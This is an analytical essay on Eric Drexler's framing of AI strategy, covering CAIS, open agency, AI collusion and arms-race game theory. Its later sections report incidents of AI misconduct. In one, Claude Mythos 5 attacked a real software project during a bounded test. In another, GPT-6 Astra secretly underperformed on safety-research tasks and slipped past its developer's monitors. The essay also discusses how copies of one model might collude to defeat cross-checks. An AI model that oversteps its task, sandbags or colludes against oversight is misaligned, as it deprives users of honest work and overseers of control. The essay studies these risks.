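# Eric Drexler's hypercapable-world framing for AI strategy

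## What does Drexler mean by a hypercapable world?

Eric Drexler is an engineer who studies the long-term effects of technology. He uses "hypercapable world" to mean one in which AI has greatly expanded what people can design, build and put to use. Hypercapability, as he uses the term, is the ability to quickly develop and scale solutions to a very wide range of complex problems, given coherent objectives, which the capability itself does not supply.

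Drexler became known for his work in nanotechnology, the engineering of devices at the scale of molecules. In *About the Author*, he traces that work from a 1981 paper through his doctoral research at MIT, which became the book *Nanosystems*. He was later a senior research fellow at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and now works at RAND Europe, a policy research organisation. In his talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) recalled discussing AI safety around 1990 with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who chaired his doctoral committee. He set out the talk's ideas in full in a 2019 report on Comprehensive AI Services, which models general intelligence as a growing range of services that perform tasks, including the development of new services.

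Since 2024, Drexler has published a series of essays on Substack under the title *AI Prospects*. They cover flawless software, arms races, verification between rival states and the division of vastly expanded resources. He drew the essays together in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which was online by 15 January 2026 and is presented as a synthesis of twenty-seven articles. Drexler discloses there that Anthropic's model Claude summarised the core of the series and that he steered and edited the result. In the LessWrong discussion of *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, one commenter complained of "vague big metaphors" that explain no mechanism. The complaint is partly fair when applied to the synthesis, which is heavily compressed, but the earlier essays contain most of the mechanisms.

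### Five linked claims

Much writing on AI risk begins with an agent, a system that acts on the world over time to pursue its own goals. A superintelligence there is usually an agent that outperforms people at nearly everything. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's behaviour and goals match what its developers and users intend. One reason to expect trouble is instrumental convergence, the thesis that systems with very different open-ended goals would all tend to seek resources and self-preservation. For example, having more computers and no off switch would help a system whether its goal is to prove as many theorems as possible or to make as many paper clips as possible.

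Drexler accepts this reasoning for systems that pursue unbounded goals persistently. What he denies, in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, is that high capability has to come with such goals. Evolution gave animals a drive to survive because those without it left no descendants, whereas developers train AI models to perform tasks. He therefore writes of "superintelligent-level" AI, which outperforms people at the tasks in question whether or not anyone packages it as an agent. From there his argument runs in five steps:

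1. Intelligence is a resource, not an entity. People can copy AI capabilities, combine them and assign them to different jobs, much as they do with computing power, without creating one agent that holds them all.
2. AI expands implementation capacity, which is the ability to take complex systems all the way from a first design, through development and production, to large-scale use and later improvement.
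3. Greater implementation capacity changes what rivals can gain. If total resources could grow enormously, securing that growth matters more than securing a larger share of it.
4. No state can be confident of winning an AI race, and this uncertainty presses rivals to cooperate.
5. Verification and defence make cooperation safe. States would need ways to check on one another without exposing all their secrets, and defences good enough that attack no longer pays.

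Everything Drexler says about rival states depends on his claim about implementation capacity. Without a large increase in what people can build and deploy, even a very clever chatbot would not create a great expansion of wealth to share or let anyone put up new defences quickly.

### Reasoning backwards from success

Drexler describes how a good outcome could be reached, without predicting that it will be. In *AI Options, not ‘Optimism’*, he separates the spectator, who estimates the odds of success, from the participant, who looks for ways to achieve it. A participant starts from a good outcome, asks what it would require, then asks what each of those requirements would require. For example, secure computing roughly requires software with mathematical proofs of correctness, writing such software at scale roughly requires AI that can produce the proofs, and that AI has to be steerable.

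Drexler writes the rule as a conditional probability. If success depends on solving problems X, Y and Z, a planner working on X should use P(solve X | solve Y, solve Z), the chance of solving X given that the other two are solved. The planner is planning for worlds where the whole plan succeeds, and in those worlds somebody has solved Y and Z, so the planner can count on those solutions and use them. The largest such assumption is that superintelligent-level AI can be steered. Drexler defends it by arguing that if such AI cannot be steered, no other plan matters much.

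That is a sound way to find options but a poor way to divide effort among them, because a planner also has to know how likely the assumed condition is, and whether a step that helps if AI is steerable also makes AI less likely to be steerable. Building advanced AI quickly to deploy defences could be such a step. *AI optimization not options or optimism*, a reply on LessWrong, raises a similar worry using the story of William Tell. Shooting an apple off his son's head may have been unprecedented, but Tell's skill at archery was not. The reply concludes that AI development must pause while people acquire the skill they need.

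Drexler's method still involves some prediction. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, one commenter objects to a "track record of extremely poor long-term prediction". Another credits his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* with foreseeing a global hypertext system within a decade, and adds that Drexler has almost entirely stopped predicting dates. Conditional planning makes dates less important, but Drexler also predicts unconditionally that AI will expand implementation capacity, and that prediction can be tested.

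### From design to adaptation

In *The Platform*, Drexler divides implementation into five overlapping stages. When he writes that AI "can" speed up a stage, he means that it will eventually be able to as it advances. An example product, such as a heat pump for old blocks of flats, makes the stages easier to follow.

Design turns loose wishes into specifications, then into candidate plans. Tenants want quiet, and the landlord wants something that fits the existing shaft. An AI system could question both, convert their answers into limits on noise, size and cost, and generate hundreds of layouts for engineers to compare. Engineers would reject most of them, which is part of Drexler's point that a model can generate even a very ambitious plan as a bounded task, with no stake in whether anyone carries it out.

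Development is the cycle of building prototypes, testing them and correcting the design. Automated rigs could run many versions of the heat pump through simulated winters and send the measurements straight back to the design models. For production, the next stage, Drexler expects AI to design specialised machines that are faster and cheaper than robots that imitate factory workers. He cites one that can assemble more than 300 million units a year of a single product, roughly ten every second, and can do nothing else. A machine like that for the heat pump's valves would first need to be designed, developed and built, so production capacity depends on an earlier round of the same workflow.

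Deployment covers distribution, installation and use. AI could handle most of the transport and setup, and a conversational control panel could mean tenants don't need to read the manual. Adaptation comes next. If units near the sea corrode, for example, monitoring systems detect the problem and the product goes back to design, where the remedy may be a software change or a new casing.

Because the definition is end-to-end, one slow stage can limit the overall speedup. If each of the five stages takes a year, in sequence, and AI makes design, development and adaptation ten times faster but doesn't change production or deployment, the total falls from five years to 2.3, only about twice as fast. If all five stages become ten times faster, it falls to six months. Drexler argues in *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* that the same is true of research, where relaxing a single bottleneck "yields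 only incremental change" while breaking all of them would mean a revolution. He therefore needs a reason to think that the slowest stages will speed up too.

### The bypass principle

His reason is that AI-driven change will often go around the obstacles that analysts think AI must overcome before much can happen, such as a job too varied to automate or a company too rigid to change. He calls this *The Bypass Principle* in a January 2025 essay.

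It can do so at several scales. Within a job, people can split the work into parts and automate those that suit AI, without a system that replaces the whole employee. Drexler thinks automating 90% of a production system could multiply human effort about tenfold. That holds if workers can spread their effort across ten times as much output, but a single project still can't finish faster than the remaining human work allows. Within a process, AI systems could hold parallel conversations with everyone who will use a new product and reconcile their requirements, replacing months of meetings. Where a whole organisation resists, a competitor built around AI can take its customers. Drexler thinks this will work best in supply chains, because a manufacturer's customers care about its outputs and very little about how it runs internally.

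Drexler extends the idea to regulation and research. AI could help engineers design products that comply with the rules from the start, and could find jurisdictions with lighter rules. His evidence on research is weaker. He cites a Los Alamos study in which scientists who had used OpenAI's o1 model for several days reported "good to excellent" productivity gains, but these were the scientists' own ratings, and o1 is now an old model.

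Removing the bottleneck in AI research would speed up the removal of all the others. In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler describes a feedback process in which many tools each make some part of research easier, helping researchers build better tools. Software that computed the gradients used in training spared researchers from deriving them by hand and opened deep learning to many more people. Better methods for choosing training settings often made the search at least ten times more efficient. The older literature instead imagined a single agent that rewrites its own code, becomes more intelligent, and so rewrites it better. Drexler thinks the feedback is real but that it is a mistake to attribute it to a "self". His November 2025 essay, *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, describes an accelerating process "with no persistent self".

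The distinction matters more for control than for speed. Research spread over many tools and people gives somebody many chances to inspect a result or refuse a step, but it could still move very fast. It could also become less distributed. Drexler acknowledges the view that today's ecosystem will collapse into a single opaque agent, and answers only that he thinks the effort to prevent this is "probably adequate".

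### How far capacity has grown

The best evidence for Drexler's view comes from software. Bun is a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which rules out many memory errors before a program runs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimated that rewriting the 535,496 lines of Zig would take a small team a full year. He did it in 11 days with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes the model and bought Bun in December 2025.

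The method looks much like the division of labour that Drexler describes. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, had it write down the rules, and tried them on three files before turning to all 1,448. At first the parallel copies of Claude disrupted one another's work, so he changed their instructions. He then ran 64 copies at once, which wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute. For each copy that wrote code, at least two others saw only the changes and looked only for faults. When something went wrong, Sumner fixed the process that generated the code, then regenerated the code.

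Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, began shipping the port to users on 17 June, about six weeks after the first commits. Willison (2026), a programmer, examined his own copy of Claude Code and found a version of Bun newer than any public release. Sumner reports that startup became 10% faster on Linux and that hardly anyone noticed any other difference. Since Sumner used Claude Code to do the port, and Claude Code itself runs on Bun, this is a small working example of Drexler's recursive improvement. A model helped an engineer improve the software that the model's own tool runs on, without any agent altering itself.

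It was close to an ideal case, though. The old program provided the design, and developers could use an existing test suite with a million assertions to check whether the new one behaved the same way. Software has almost no production stage, and one company owned the model, the product and a major user of the product. Access to such a model can also depend on a government. Gergely recalls in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that US export controls had made the model unavailable when he met Sumner in San Francisco.

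The Remote Labor Index is a broader test of design and development. It measures how often AI agents' work on real paid freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025 and reported a score of 2.5% for the best agent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. That is a very fast rise, and the scores may understate what AI adds, since an agent gets no credit for doing half a project well, even if a person could finish the rest. The index also does not measure whether clients reorganise their work to use the results.

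Evidence on factories is much thinner. Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026 with a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines. The robot succeeded 96% of the time, but one failure in 25 is a lot on a production line. The demonstration is also an imperfect test of Drexler's claim, since he expects the larger gains from specialised machinery that AI designs. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) discusses the common forecast that exotic technologies will follow within a few years of automated AI research, and calls for more thought about what it would take to build them.

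The effect is hard to find in the economy as a whole. The economist Jason Furman estimated in November 2026 that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, and called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Countries buy data centres in the hope of increasing their implementation capacity, so the spending does not prove that capacity has increased. Drexler wrote in *The Platform* that change would come "slowly at first". Furman's figures are consistent with that, but they would also be consistent with change that never speeds up.

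### Do organisations set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give the strongest reason to expect the slow part to last. They regard advanced AI as transformative, but argue that the pace of social change will depend on "the speed of human and organizational change more than progress in capabilities". They oppose the view that superintelligence will simply remove these bottlenecks. Their argument builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), which counts even transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal".

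Drexler is closer to that view than they are, but he argues for it: old organisations need not learn new habits if new ones can replace them. But replacement is also organisational change. A new heat pump maker needs capital, a site, permits and customers who trust it, and AI shortens only some of those waits. Better paperwork will not shorten a trial that has to run through a winter, and looser rules abroad do not help someone installing a heat pump in a flat in Leeds. The bypass principle does show that the slowest incumbent need not determine how fast change happens. The speed then depends on how fast newcomers can grow, which will differ greatly between software and, say, hospitals.

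So far the evidence is split in the same way. Where one person could make the decisions and a test could check the work, a year's labour took days. Across the economy, measured productivity has lagged far behind AI benchmark scores, as Kapoor and colleagues would expect. It would be strong evidence for Drexler if AI-intensive newcomers took large shares of physical industries from established firms.

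The two sides are closer on whether the obstacles are worth having. Kapoor and colleagues value existing institutions as a source of stability, though they want them reformed. Drexler concedes at the end of *The Bypass Principle* that obstacles to achievement "have also blocked folly". His strategy also depends on organisations that no competitor can replace. A customer can leave a slow supplier, but if a country's only defence ministry is slow to adopt a new kind of defence, no rival can take its place.

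## Can superhuman AI be used without a single agent in charge?

Drexler thinks superhuman AI can be used without a single agent in charge, and he first argued this at length in his 2019 report on Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). When he drafted it, between 2016 and 2018, writers on AI risk often pictured the danger as a single opaque agent that improves itself and maximises one utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score. If the makers of such an agent choose the wrong rule, they may not get a chance to correct it.

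Drexler pointed out that AI research consists of separate tasks, such as designing training methods, building benchmarks and laying out chips, and that none of them requires a system that is good at everything. Developers can automate these tasks one by one. As they do, they can produce new AI services faster, until the services cover almost anything people want done. One of these services is developing new services, which makes the collection as a whole general. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, his slides for a January 2019 workshop, Drexler (2019) summarized this as "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.

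Agents still exist in this model as one kind of product among many, such as a system that drives a car. But AI progress doesn't require a self-improving agent, and by the time anyone could build one, the same technology would already provide the services that were supposed to justify building it.

Drexler's standard example is translation. A superb translation system might need superhuman knowledge of chemistry, history and slang, but its task is still to turn one text into another. More knowledge improves the translation without broadening the task.

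The report also responds to a mathematical argument for expecting a single agent. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anything whose choices meet certain consistency conditions must act as if it maximises the expected value of some utility function. Drexler replies that this doesn't mean any very capable system will be a maximiser that wants to shape the world, because the conditions are too easy to meet. A system that never acts meets them, and so does one that acts only once, since it has no second choice to be inconsistent with. A group of consistent systems also doesn't have to be consistent as a group. Suppose three services rank plans A, B and C from best to worst as ABC, BCA and CAB. By majority vote, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no utility function describes the group's choices.

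This shows only that a system of services need not behave as one agent. Drexler grants that people could assemble services into a unitary agent, and that evolutionary pressures could produce agent-like behaviour nobody intended.

### What language models changed

The slides call CAIS "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", but the description soon needed revising. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, Matthew Barnett (2023) wrote that the report had led him to picture developers training a separate model from scratch for every task. Developers instead turned to foundation models, which a company trains once on broad data and then adapts cheaply to many uses.

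Barnett used invented figures to explain why this matters. If automating each task costs $1 trillion, companies will automate the most profitable tasks first and the rest over decades. If general intelligence costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion to automate, but each later one costs a thousandth of that. The economy could then go quickly from almost no automation to almost complete automation. Only a few firms could afford the upfront cost, so AI development would also be far more concentrated than a reader of the 2019 report might have expected.

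Drexler accepted part of this in his June 2025 essay *Orchestrating Intelligence*, where he admits he "had no idea of the potential strength and generality of LLMs" (large language models). He argues there that generality will become a specialised role, in which a large model interprets a request, divides up the work and passes the pieces to smaller specialists. He reasons that a model ten times larger also needs about ten times as much training data, so training it takes roughly a hundred times as much computing. The computing needed to train one model with 500 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) could therefore train a hundred models with 50 billion each. He cites Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools and draws on 59 databases.

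So far Barnett has been closer to right about who makes the models, since a few companies build the leading ones, which are very general. Drexler concedes that scaling up general models has been easiest, because the people who could build a good cardiology model work in hospitals and rarely know how to train one. He expects AI assistance to remove that obstacle. Drexler has a better claim to have predicted how people would first encounter powerful AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, credits him in the newsletter Import AI (2026) with seeing before ChatGPT that it would arrive as a set of services that work together rather than as an inscrutable independent agent.

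The safety argument had already changed by then. *The Open Agency Model*, an essay Drexler wrote after large language models appeared, describes an arrangement in which AI models generate many plans on request, other systems criticise the plans, and others carry out the chosen plan in small steps. He adds that the open agency model "describes roles and relationships, not the systems that fill those roles", so one large AI model could fill them all.

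This substantially changes what keeps the systems safe. The services of 2019 were safe partly because each was built for one job. In an open agency, the limits come from how people arrange the work: what prompt each copy of a model receives, what it may spend and whom it can contact. The Substack essays later made the human role explicit. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, from January 2025, Drexler has people choose between plans with advice from AI systems, and argues that advanced AI can be used safely without a breakthrough in alignment. He still calls progress in alignment extraordinarily important, partly because it makes AI more useful.

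### Building a tram line

Suppose a city wants a new tram line and has access to AI that plans better than any engineer. The city could give one system the goal, the budget and the authority to sign contracts, or it could divide the job, as in Drexler's agency architecture.

Several AI systems, perhaps from different companies, would compete to propose routes and construction plans, and the city would discard most of their work. At this stage a proposal is only a document, and the system that wrote it cannot carry it out. Other systems would look for faults in the proposals. One might find that the cheapest route crosses unstable ground, and another that the passenger forecasts assume a housing estate nobody has approved.

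The council then decides. Its members can question the critics, ask for a version that spares the market square, or reject every proposal. Once they approve a plan, specialised systems carry it out. One designs the track bed, another orders rails, and each has a budget, a deadline and access only to what its task requires. Drexler stresses in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* that the limits apply to authority and resources, not capability. For example, a system can be excellent at ordering rails without being able to buy land.

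Separate systems monitor spending, safety and progress, and report to people. If a digger hits a Victorian sewer, the monitors report it, the planners propose detours and the council chooses again. Drexler thinks this removes much of the problem of corrigibility, which means building an AI system that lets people correct it. Sensible plans already include a way to revise them, and a planning model takes the revised goal as a new prompt.

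Large organisations already work this way, and this arrangement shares their weaknesses. Councillors who receive a 4,000-page plan and a favourable summary may approve whatever the summary recommends, and a bored official can sign off on a plan without weighing the options. People keep control here only if they have the time and expertise to use it.

### Does training produce a will to survive?

An agency would be far harder to run if every capable system in it were trying to preserve itself and gain power. Drexler doubts that they all would be, mainly because evolution and training select for different things. Animals' abilities all evolved in the service of survival. Developers adjust a model's parameters to reduce its errors on tasks, and they keep the architectures and training methods that give useful results. This process does not reward a particular system for continuing to exist.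 Drexler compares it to breeding domestic animals. A dairy cow gives far more milk than its wild ancestors did and would fare badly without a farmer.

Drexler accepts instrumental convergence for systems that persistently pursue unbounded goals. He argues that the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the thesis in *Superintelligence* for agents with final goals, and that many later writers dropped this condition and applied the thesis to anything sufficiently intelligent.

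Drexler lists several other ways a model can acquire such behaviour. Language models learn from text by and about people who want to live and to win, and they can reproduce those patterns when the context prompts them. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its actions, can make it more goal-directed, and so can commercial pressure. He calls the result "contingent agency" because it depends on conditions that people can change. The essay's title therefore overstates his argument. Drexler argues that a drive to survive isn't built into intelligence, which leaves open how often training will produce something similar.

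Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, expects AI to want things once it becomes good at long tasks. Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, defines wanting by behaviour alone. A system wants an outcome if it keeps bringing that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Long tasks in the real world are full of surprises, so a system that completes them has to keep returning to its target after each one. An attempt to switch the system off would be another obstacle to reaching that target. He adds that the target may not be the one its developers intended, just as evolution selected people for having descendants and they went on to invent birth control.

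The best reply came from a commenter on the same post. If a system pursues whatever its prompt specifies, and adapts to obstacles, then its user can change its goal by changing the prompt. Arguments about AI taking control depend on a goal that people cannot change, and a system can persist at a task without having such a goal. But the commenter assumes that the system really is pursuing what the prompt specifies, so the reply doesn't answer Soares's second claim.

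Another doubt is whether every task limits the resources a system can use. Drexler wrote in his 2026 synthesis that optimisation means minimising the use of resources. In the LessWrong discussion of *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a commenter called this "just flatly false" and gave the example of a salesman who wants to sell as much as possible. The commenter is right about optimisation in general. Drexler could answer that the salesman works within limits set by his employer, such as a territory, a quarter and an expense account. But the translation system in the 2019 report has no use for extra resources once it has finished a sentence, whereas a system that maximises sales could use every extra pound and customer list, so its limits hold only if something outside the system enforces them.

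In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project while carrying out a bounded task in a test. The institute said no harm resulted. The test ran with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards, so a well-built agency might have blocked the attack. But giving the model a bounded task did not keep its methods within bounds, which is close to what Soares predicted. The incident is not evidence that the model had a goal of its own that outlasted the task.

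OpenAI's finding of November 2026 is more awkward for Drexler. On matched coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities research, and it didn't tell users it was doing worse. OpenAI associated the drop with the model's ethical doubts and found that the gap had grown during reinforcement learning. The model wasn't seeking survival or power, but a service that secretly gives some users worse work is not simply performing its task. The work that suffered was presented as safety research, which is where Drexler most wants to use untrusted AI.

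Other results support Drexler. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that misconduct in one sandbox test, where a model works inside a closed-off computer environment, fell from 39% of scenarios with Claude Mythos 5 to 3.1% with Claude Mythos 5.2. If misconduct were a fixed consequence of high capability, it should not fall this much in a newer model that is at least as capable. The newer model's output also included suspicions of being tested more often, so the improvement outside tests could be smaller. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap between safety and capabilities work.

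Together, the results fit "contingent agency" quite well. They don't support the idea that training for performance produces an obedient tool by default, since that training widened the gap in GPT-6 Astra.

### Would the systems collude?

Drexler's architecture is meant to work even when individual systems are untrustworthy, provided they don't work together against the people who use them. Minsky urged him to publish this idea, that people can get trustworthy answers from several untrustworthy systems by making them check one another. The common objection is that superhuman systems would recognize what the arrangement is for and cooperate with one another anyway.

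In the 2019 report, Drexler answers that collusion depends on who is involved and how they interact. It is easiest among a few similar actors who meet often and can see what the others do, and hard among many strangers with opposed interests, especially if any one of them can expose it. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) adds free communication to the conditions that help collusion. Drexler argues that good engineering already favours the conditions that hinder it, because a customer wants several competing proposals and several critics, and has no reason to let them all talk to one another.

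The table sets out his conditions and then applies them to an agency in which copies of one general model fill every role.

| | Helps collusion | Hinders collusion | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many | Many |
| Who has to take part | Some of them | All of them | All, if one objection can stop a plan |
| Similarity | Shared history and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Shared training, with different assigned roles |
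| Communication | Any system can reach any other | A few limited channels | Depends on the design |
| Decisions | Repeated, with visible actions | One-off, mostly unobserved | Depends on the design |
| Knowledge of the situation | Common to all | Differs between systems | Largely common, from training |

Copies of one model do badly on similarity and shared knowledge, the factors a designer can do least about. Barnett raised a version of this problem when he noted that most important AI systems would descend from a few base models, so a flaw in one could spread throughout the economy. In the LessWrong discussion of *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a commenter argued that copies of ChatGPT have the same values and memories, so little divides them into factions, and that if they tried to take control they would act much like a single agent. Barnett replied that GPT-4 did not plot or coordinate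 with other instances of itself, and that its values varied somewhat with the prompt. That was a fair description of GPT-4, but it offers little reassurance about its successors.

In the worst case, the systems are intelligent enough to infer that others like them exist and to cooperate without communicating. Drexler replies that they would also infer that systems unlike them exist, including hostile judges, and would conclude that collusion was too risky. This answer, too, depends on variety, because the conclusion no longer follows if all the judges are copies.

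Shared faults can defeat the checks without any collusion. Suppose each of five critics has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw in the tram plan. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If they are copies with exactly the same blind spot, the chance is still 1 in 5. Real copies would fall in between, because different prompts and information lead them to notice different things. Sumner relied on that when he used copies of Claude to find faults, but he also had a test suite to catch what they all missed, and a tram line has none.

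In tests of Claude Mythos 5, the model often said that attacking the project would be harmful when researchers asked about it separately. A copy acting as critic might therefore object to something that a copy acting as executor would do. The OpenAI case is a better argument for using models from different developers. OpenAI's own monitors mostly missed GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research, but a customer who gave the same tasks to a model without this gap could have noticed that Astra was falling short.

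So the collusion argument is strong for the agency Drexler describes but much weaker for the cheapest one to build, which uses a single company's best model in every role. *Orchestrating Intelligence* predicts that models from many groups will check one another. If a few foundation models stay far ahead of the rest, customers will have to give up some quality to get that variety.

Memory creates another tension. The collusion argument supports using fixed models that start each problem with no memory of earlier ones, and so have no history on which to build a conspiracy. But Drexler wrote in November 2025 that persistent knowledge and accumulated skills will be valuable as AI takes on more complex work. He is probably right that a system can keep knowledge without developing a desire to preserve itself, but systems that remember their past dealings can still coordinate more easily.

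### Who would want an agent anyway?

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who recommends Drexler's work, writes in *How and why to read Drexler on AI* that, in Drexler's view, agents "need not be on the critical path to transformative impacts". He then asks under what circumstances people would still want agents, which he thinks Drexler says little about.

In the 2019 report, Drexler gives a partial answer by separating tactical decisions from strategic ones. He argues that people will hand over tactical control despite the risks, because a few milliseconds can matter in markets and on battlefields. Strategic decisions allow more time, and their quality matters more than their speed. A system good enough to make an excellent decision could instead suggest an excellent option for a person to approve. Leaders also tend to like being in charge, which gives them a reason to keep strategic decisions for themselves.

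That argument is persuasive about mayors and generals, but less so about someone who wants an AI system to make money unattended and gains nothing from being consulted. Authority could also pass to AI gradually. The tram company might automate the approval of small orders, then of large ones, then of changes to the schedule, each time because the human step takes a week and almost never changes the result. After a few years, the council would still choose the route, but people would decide little else. Drexler recognizes this danger, at least in business. In the 2019 report, he warns of enormous risks from autonomous corporations that pursue profit without constraint, and in his November 2025 essay, he describes economic pressure as a worse route to agency than the others he lists.

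Drexler's fallback is that dangerous agents would arrive in a world that already has superintelligent-level services, which people could use to build defences in advance. Safety then depends on how the most powerful users of AI, including rival states, use it. A government that expects a rival to take humans out of decisions for the sake of speed has a reason to do so first.

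## Would abundance and uncertainty lead rival states to cooperate?

Drexler's first answer to that pressure is that if AI could multiply the resources rivals divide between them, each would gain far more by making sure the growth happens than by fighting for a bigger share of it. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk in London, Drexler (2018) asked his audience to imagine a thousandfold increase in resources. His 2024 essay of the same title develops the argument. The name joins "utopia" to the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who counted a change as an improvement if it made somebody better off and nobody worse off. A Paretotopian outcome is an attainable future that leaves almost everyone better off than today and almost no one worse off.

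### How abundance changes the odds

Suppose two states each hold half of a total of 1. If the total stays fixed, one can gain only what the other loses. If it grows by half and one state takes 90%, the other falls from 0.5 to 0.15. But if the total grows a thousandfold, a state with only a 10% share has 100, which is two hundred times what it started with.

Drexler measures the value of resources by their logarithm, so every doubling adds the same value, whether from $100,000 to $200,000 or from $100 million to $200 million. If the value of today's holding is set at zero, an equal share after thousandfold growth is worth ln 1000, or 6.91, and a 90% share is worth ln 1800, or 7.50. He concludes that trying to grab 90% is not worth the risk of conflict.

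He does not calculate how good the odds of success would have to be, but they follow from his assumptions. If p is the chance that a grab succeeds, grabbing pays when

p × (value of 90%) + (1 − p) × (value after failure) > value of 50%.

The table gives the break-even value of p for three different costs of failure.

| Growth in the total | Value of a 50% share | Value of a 90% share | Failure leaves today's holding | Failure leaves 10% of the new total | Failure destroys 99% of today's holding |
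|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.59 | 0% | 73% | 89% |
| 1.5-fold | 0.41 | 0.99 | 41% | 73% | 90% |
| 1,000-fold | 6.91 | 7.50 | 92% | 73% | 95% |

If a failed grab forfeits only the growth, abundance greatly raises the chance of success a state should require before attempting one. The threshold is 41% for a state facing 1.5-fold growth and 92% for one facing thousandfold growth.

If the loser still gets a tenth of the new total, a grab breaks even at 73% odds of success however large the total becomes, because growth multiplies every outcome equally. If a failed grab brings ruin, the odds have to be very good even without growth. Abundance therefore matters most when conflict would destroy the growth but leave most existing wealth intact, as a war over data centres might. A rivalry fought through trade restrictions might only slow the loser down, in which case the prospect of abundance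 gives the stronger side little extra reason to hold back.

Drexler also argues that gaining a larger share seems less valuable when total resources are greater. Logarithmic utility does not support this, because moving from a 50% share to a 90% share is worth 0.59 in every row. He acknowledges the problem in a note to the essay, and replies that most people would care far more about doubling their present income than about doubling a windfall of $100 million. That is probably true of people spending money on themselves, but less obviously true of a defence ministry, which can always use a larger budget.

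He also cautions that the argument assumes leaders face, in effect, one decision about the whole expansion. If a thousandfold increase came as ten doublings, and a failed grab forfeited only the next doubling, the break-even odds at the first step would be 54%. Leaders who look one budget or one election ahead would see something much closer to ordinary growth.

Status is a smaller problem, since rankings can stay the same while everyone gets richer. In the talk, Drexler imagines billionaires building starships while the global poor have orbital spacecraft. But he concedes that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic". A state with nine times its rival's resources could buy nine times as many weapons, and the rival might care more about that than about its own new wealth. Drexler answers that sufficiently good defences would let one side be much richer without threatening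 the other, so the economic argument depends on the military one.

### Why a good outcome may not be enough

In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler turns to the military choice. Each of two great powers can cooperate, by building defences that both can check, or seek domination. He gives the outcomes these illustrative values:

| | B cooperates | B seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A +95, B +95 | A −100, B +100 |
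| **A seeks domination** | A +100, B −100 | ±100 for each, uncertain |

The gap between 95 and 100 is small because, when abundance makes the total enormous, a state that shares it gets nearly as much as one that takes it all. Drexler thinks states fail to cooperate because they believe the top-left outcome is impossible. No state will volunteer to be dominated, so mutual competition looks like the only realistic outcome. He calls this a failure of knowledge and imagination, since people who expect superintelligent-level AI to do almost anything rarely ask whether it could make both sides secure.

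Better knowledge would not be enough, though. Suppose each state values mutual competition at 0, the average of winning and losing. If B cooperates, A gets 100 by seeking domination and 95 by cooperating. If B seeks domination, A gets 0 by doing the same and −100 by cooperating. A does better by seeking domination whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose sensibly and get 0, though both could have had 95. The dilemma remains as long as competing is better than being dominated, and many leaders have believed it was, even when competing risked nuclear war.

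Drexler does say that states would choose cooperation given "mutual confidence", which verification is supposed to provide. Suppose a state that secretly seeks domination is caught with probability d, and that both sides then go back to competing. Cheating is now worth 100 × (1 − d), which is less than the 95 from cooperating once d is above 5%. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, argues that arms control for AI is unwise partly because states can hide software and training data so easily that reliable verification is nearly impossible. But in this example, even an unreliable inspector who misses nine violations in ten would make cheating worth less than cooperating.

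That threshold is sensitive to the assumed payoffs. If leaders value victory at 200 instead of 100, the probability of detection must exceed 52.5%. Drexler admits that his figures count only material welfare and may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary, reclaiming sacred national soil". If a state caught cheating keeps a head start worth 90, the probability must exceed 50%, because the state loses so little by being caught.

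Even good verification leaves two stable outcomes. A state should cooperate if it expects its rival to cooperate, but should still race if it expects its rival to race, because a state that cooperates and fails to detect its rival's cheating loses 100. Something has to move both states from expecting a race to expecting cooperation. Drexler proposes coercive cooperation, pressing a rival to accept an arrangement that benefits both sides, and he expects much of the pressure to come from the dangers of the race.

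### Can anyone be sure of winning?

Drexler sets out those dangers in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, arguing that neither side can know enough to be confident of victory. Experts disagree even about what current AI can do. New training methods can reduce the need for computing power, so a lead in chips may matter less than it seems. As AI takes over more AI research, sudden advances become more likely. Each side is also unsure what the other knows, has built or has stolen. He cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that went undetected inside critical US infrastructure for years. Even a technical lead may not win a war, because weapons often perform unexpectedly against an enemy who adapts.

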